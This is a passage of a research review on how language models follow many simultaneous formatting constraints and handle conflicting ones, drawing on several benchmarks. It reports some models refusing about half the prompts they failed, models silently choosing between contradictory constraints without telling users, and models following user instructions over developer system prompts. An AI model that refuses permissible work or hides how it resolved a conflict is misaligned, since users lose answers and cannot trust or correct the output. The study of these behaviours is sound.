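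The best evidence that multiplying per-constraint success rates predicts the all-constraints rate comes from ManyIFEval. For each model, Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the constraints in a prompt, each measured with nine others present. The products were within about two points of the actual all-constraints rate. The prediction is much less accurate when the same data are pooled. Averaged over all models and settings, the per-constraint rate is 84%, which predicts an all-constraints rate of 18%, but the actual average is 31%. Multiplication therefore works well for one model facing a mix of ordinary constraints, but fails on averages over unequal models and on tests where a single problem can break many constraints at once.

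Multiplying success rates explains only part of the decline, because each constraint also becomes harder to meet alongside others. When Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates for constraints presented alone, the product differed from the actual rate by 34 points on average. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.5 met single constraints 98.4% of the time. At that rate it would meet seven together 89% of the time, but it did so less than 50% of the time because its per-constraint rate had fallen to 83.8%. Vasileva is probably right that choosing pairs of constraints carefully would not avoid the problem, and the number of constraints itself seems to make each one less reliable.

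### How much of the failure belongs to the test

Vasileva gave most models up to 4,096 tokens per answer, including any reasoning before it. Claude Opus 4.7 got 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of meeting every constraint first fell below 50% at three constraints with the standard budget and at five with a larger one. The Qwen models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged more than 4,096 tokens per answer when thinking. Vasileva's scores for other reasoning models are therefore probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

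Some models lost further points because of formatting. Models had to put their final answer between two markers, and when a model left them out, the program scored its whole output, including its working notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers only 47% of the time. Omitting the markers is itself a failure to follow instructions, but it can also make an answer fail many constraints at once.

Other failures were refusals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined about half of the prompts they failed, and GPT-5.5 declined 17% of those it failed. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but it is weak evidence that the model couldn't have written one. A few refusals may even have been correct because the constraints conflicted. For example, the compatibility rules that Vasileva lists don't appear to exclude a ban on the letter "n" alongside a requirement to include the sentence "This text contains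 exactly 50 words".

The most common objection is that nobody makes such requests. Vasileva describes twelve constraints as a stress test and estimates that deployed systems typically combine two to six. A model can also pass the stranger constraints without giving a good answer. When asked for seven sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a genuine answer but failed because it miscounted by one word in two places.

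This objection is a good reason to distrust the exact threshold of five or six. It casts less doubt on the decline itself, which also appears with ManyIFEval's bullet points and word limits and with ComplexIF's everyday requirements. Kutomanov also cites AgentIF, a 2025 test that takes its instructions from real applications. The best model tested fully complied with fewer than 30% of those instructions.

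### Twelve constraints or 5,000 keywords

Arize's rerun of IFScale seems to contradict all this. Four models appear in both tests:

| Model | Arize: keywords included | Vasileva: per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | 12 constraints | All-constraints rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of 5,000 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about half of 5,000 | 78.9% | 37.2% | 6 constraints |
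| Gemini 3.1 Pro | nearly all of 5,000 | 90.5% | 17.9% | 4 constraints |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | just over half of 2,000 | 80.8% | 11.6% | 3 constraints |

The results differ mainly because the kinds of constraint differ. Required words are among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's benchmark. Models included them 80% of the time across all prompts, and that rate fell little as the prompts grew. A keyword needs no counting or tracking once written, and a business report can be lengthened to fit more of them. Answers in Vasileva's benchmark often have to be an exact length of 40 to 60 words, so a change that satisfies one constraint can easily break another.

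Arize also retried when Claude Opus 4.7 refused, whereas Vasileva counted most refusals as failures, and Gemini's low score is partly due to the missing markers. These problems affected GPT-5.5 less, but the gap between its two results is still very large. A developer with a long list of terms to include can reasonably rely on GPT-5.5, but one who needs exact lengths, a fixed layout and an ordering rule in the same short answer should check the output with a program. These results may understate what the newest models can do, since neither test included GPT-6 Astra or its successor.

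The two tests also count success differently. Arize reports the per-constraint rate, whereas the all-constraints rate would count a report with 99% of its 5,000 keywords as a failure.

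## What models do when constraints conflict

A model can face three kinds of conflict. Two constraints can contradict each other, as when a user asks for an email of exactly five sentences but later in the same request asks for at least ten. Instructions from different sources can conflict, as when a company sets up its assistant to answer only in English and a customer asks for a reply in French. And a constraint can interfere with the task, as when a strict word limit leaves little room to work through a maths problem. A correct answer can still fit within the limit, but the model is more likely to get it wrong.

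Tests with many constraints provide little evidence about how models handle contradictions, because their makers try to remove contradictory prompts. No model could satisfy such a prompt, so keeping it would lower every score without measuring skill. Vasileva estimates that about 32% of random sets of four constraints are incompatible, and 82% of sets of eight. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) uses a language model to check each list of constraints for contradictions and drop the conflicting items. *SEIF* (2026), a training method, uses a similar filter that rejects only provable contradictions, such as a request for both one sentence and three paragraphs, and keeps demands that are merely difficult, such as tight word limits.

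### Contradictory constraints

Vasileva also wrote 444 impossible prompts, each with a proof that no answer can meet every constraint. Some conflicts are obvious, such as having to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". Others take a step or two to prove. For example, if each sentence must begin with the last word of the one before, and no word may appear twice, any answer of two or more sentences breaks a rule. The 15 models met 28.2% of the individual constraints in these prompts.

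Vasileva reports three patterns in what the models gave up. The "still met" columns show the share of answers to impossible prompts that met the constraint, and the "alone" columns show how often models met it when it was the only constraint.

| Constraint models kept | Still met | Alone | Constraint models gave up | Still met | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% | 47% |
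| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| Alternate sentence lengths | 56% | 87% | Change sentence length in one direction only | 7% | 52% |

Vasileva concludes that models prefer concrete inclusions to abstract avoidance, prohibitions to requirements, and natural prose to imposed structure. But the first two rules conflict, since models keep a requirement over a prohibition in the top row and do the opposite in the next. A simpler explanation is that models keep whichever constraint they are better at, which fits all three rows. It also fits two cases that Vasileva tentatively compares to sunk costs, in which models kept an ordering puzzle or a chain of linked sentences and broke a rule about letters or repeated words. When each constraint was given alone, models also did better on the puzzle and the chain than on the rules they broke. Each of these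 two cases is based on three prompts.

It is also hard to tell whether a model gave up one constraint to meet the other or simply failed to meet it. The figures for sentence length suggest that more than a third of answers met neither constraint. Only 55 of the 444 prompts set two constraints directly against each other. The other 389 contain many constraints that cannot all be met, and the models again met the easy ones. They avoided a banned word at least 90% of the time and hit an exact word count at most 7% of the time.

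### Whether models tell the user

Vasileva's programs record which constraints an answer meets, but not whether the model pointed out the contradiction. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *ConInstruct*. They wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, reviews and similar texts, and used GPT-4o to add constraints and then contradictions, which human annotators checked and corrected.

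Models first had to say whether a request contained a conflict. Their answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of conflicts a model catches with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. About half of the requests contained a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%, which makes these scores less impressive than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results imply that it caught nearly every conflict but also reported one in about a quarter of the requests that had none.

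Then they gave models the contradictory requests as ordinary tasks. When a request had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning any problem 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it alerted the user only 45% of the time. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it chose a resolution itself and said so. More conflicts made Claude models more likely to alert the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six.

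When models did not ask for clarification, they were more likely to follow whichever constraint came later in the request. He and colleagues showed this by putting the new constraint before the original one instead of after it. Following the later constraint is a reasonable guess if the user has changed their mind, but the user may not notice that the model has guessed.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between recognising a conflict and reporting it when a prompt assigned two opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. Five small and mid-sized models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of answers when asked about it directly, but in only 22% of their answers to tasks. Another 36% of task answers mentioned some tension. In 45% of task answers the model took one side. On the buyer-and-seller prompts, 48% of answers favoured the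 buyer and 14% the seller. Roles are looser than constraints, though, and a model can often serve both by answering in two parts, as it did 23% of the time, so leaving the conflict unmentioned is less of a fault in those cases.

In *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, models identified the conflict in only 60 of 1,000 responses to contradictory requests. Neither He and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested a leading model of 2026, so today's best models may point out conflicts more often.

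### When the developer and the user disagree

Companies that build on a language model usually configure it with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that the developer's message should take precedence if it conflicts with the user's. This rule exists because a developer who offers a service to the public needs the configuration to stay in effect whatever users type.

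Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, tested whether models apply this ranking. For the part on formatting, they took prompts from IFEval and moved the constraints into the system prompt, leaving the request in the user's message. They then added an incompatible constraint to the user's message. In one example, the system prompt requires at least five sections and the user asks for no more than three. The scores show how well the answers followed the system prompt's constraints:

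| Model, % | Everything in one user message | System prompt, no conflict | System prompt, conflicting user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 |

In 87% of the formatting failures, the model followed the user's constraint and ignored the developer's. In longer conversations, the average score was 59.5% when the conflicting constraint appeared only in an earlier turn and 17.7% when the user repeated it in the latest message. This resembles the preference for later constraints in ConInstruct and suggests that these models followed the most recent instruction more than the highest-ranking one. Stating the ranking explicitly in the system prompt made no noticeable difference.

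Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, used simpler conflicts. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposing constraints, such as English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least 300 words or under 50. They put one constraint in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 prompts. The six models met these constraints 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was one, average compliance with the system prompt ranged from 9.6% (Qwen) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini).

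A model that ignored the ranking but always met one of the two constraints would have scored 50%, because the roles were swapped evenly. Scores near 10% therefore mean that a model either favoured the user's constraint or met neither. Adding emphasis to the system prompt ("You must always follow this constraint") raised GPT-4o's score from 47.0% to 63.8% on the simpler prompts. Models rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o did so in 12% of answers, and Llama 70B, which did so most often, in 20%.

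Both studies tested models from 2024, so their numbers probably understate what current models do. Newer benchmarks cover more situations. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has 499 conflicts between system prompts and users in 20 families, including forbidden words, required languages and a ban on naming competitors' brands. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents, with everyday conflicts such as whether to use markdown formatting.

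### When a constraint gets in the way of the task

The recipe in which no word may repeat, from the training experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues, is an extreme case of a constraint that spoils the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, asked whether even harmless constraints do damage. Their measure, SustainScore, works as follows:

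1. The model attempts a set of tasks without constraints, and the researchers keep only those it solves.
2. They derive constraints from each correct answer, such as its length, a word it contains or the method it uses. The model's own answer already meets them, so they cannot make the task impossible.
3. They add five of these constraints to the task, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure, and run the model again.

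SustainScore = tasks solved both without and with the constraints / tasks solved without them

A model unaffected by the constraints would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 91.4% across mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 76.3% and still solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had solved without the constraints, although it met 90.9% of individual constraints on IFEval.

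Longer prompts might cause some of this loss, so the researchers also reworded maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. Six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved in the original wording. Qi and colleagues call this loss negligible, but it averaged 5.4%, compared with 10.6% for the same models with constraints, so about half of the loss on mathematics may come from changing the prompt at all. Adding more constraints after the first made little further difference. Across 15 smaller models, the models still solved 88% to 90% of the maths problems with a single constraint, depending on its type, and 87% with all five.

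In another test, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords from their own correct solutions. On average they included over 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the problems, a decline that a benchmark checking only for keywords would not have measured. Most of the decline in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, reports a much larger effect, with a formatting constraint cutting one model's accuracy on school-level arithmetic from 93% to 27%, but the two figures come from different tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93.3% of single problems without a formatting constraint, and scored 26.7% on sets of three problems with one. On single problems, the constraint lowered its accuracy only to 85.9%. There is no score for sets of three without the constraint, so it is unclear how much of the remaining fall the constraint caused.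 The model also did better on sets of five problems (53.7%) than on sets of three, which is hard to explain as an effect of formatting. When the tasks were the same, accuracy fell by 3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 11 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Mittal also measured the reverse effect by adding an unrelated question to an IFEval prompt. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with the original constraint by 2.5 points for o4-mini, 7 for Llama and 10.7 for DeepSeek. Compliance fell most for constraints on the end of the answer, while models mostly still obeyed bans on commas or certain words.

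Some of the failures that Mittal describes as forgetting look more like disagreements about how much of the answer a constraint covers. For one prompt, the model had to write a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, and then summarize a news article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary after it, which the scoring program marked as a failure. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal put the constraint under a heading at the top and added a reminder at the end. That version also removed the original writing task, so the constraint clearly covered the whole answer. With several constraints at once, a reminder alone raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points on average.

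### What should a model do with a contradiction?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should ask for clarification when constraints conflict. He et al. rate asking as the most desirable behaviour because it leaves the decision to the user, but Zhang et al. mark it down because it treats the user's wishes as equal to the developer's.

| Response to a contradiction | All-constraints rate | Per-constraint rate | ConInstruct | IHEval |
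|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the higher-ranking instruction | Fail | Partial credit | Does not apply, since one user wrote both | Full credit |
| Meet as many constraints as possible, without comment | Fail | Highest credit available | Worst outcome | Loses credit wherever the user's constraint wins |
| Ask which constraint matters | Fail | Little or none | Best outcome | Loses credit |
| Refuse | Fail | Little or none | No credit unless the model explains the conflict | Loses credit |

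Much of this disagreement comes from the difference in settings. In ConInstruct, the user wrote both constraints and can fix the mistake in seconds, so it makes sense for the model to ask. In IHEval, the developer wrote one of the constraints and isn't there to ask, and the user may have no right to change it, so it makes sense for the model to obey the system prompt.

Models told to ask about conflicts can also question requests that have none, a problem that a test made up only of contradictory prompts cannot detect. When He and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them, it asked in 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but also in 40% of requests with none. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 84% and 22%. Even at 22%, most people would soon tire of the unnecessary questions.

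For short tasks, a good compromise is often for the model to answer and add a sentence saying which constraint it dropped. The user gets a usable answer and learns about the conflict. ConInstruct counts this as acknowledging the conflict, Geng and colleagues remove such remarks before checking the answer, and IHEval's looser scoring allows a brief opening explanation. This compromise works less well when another program reads the output, because an extra sentence can prevent the program from parsing the answer. The model then needs a separate place to report the conflict, such as an error field the developer has provided.
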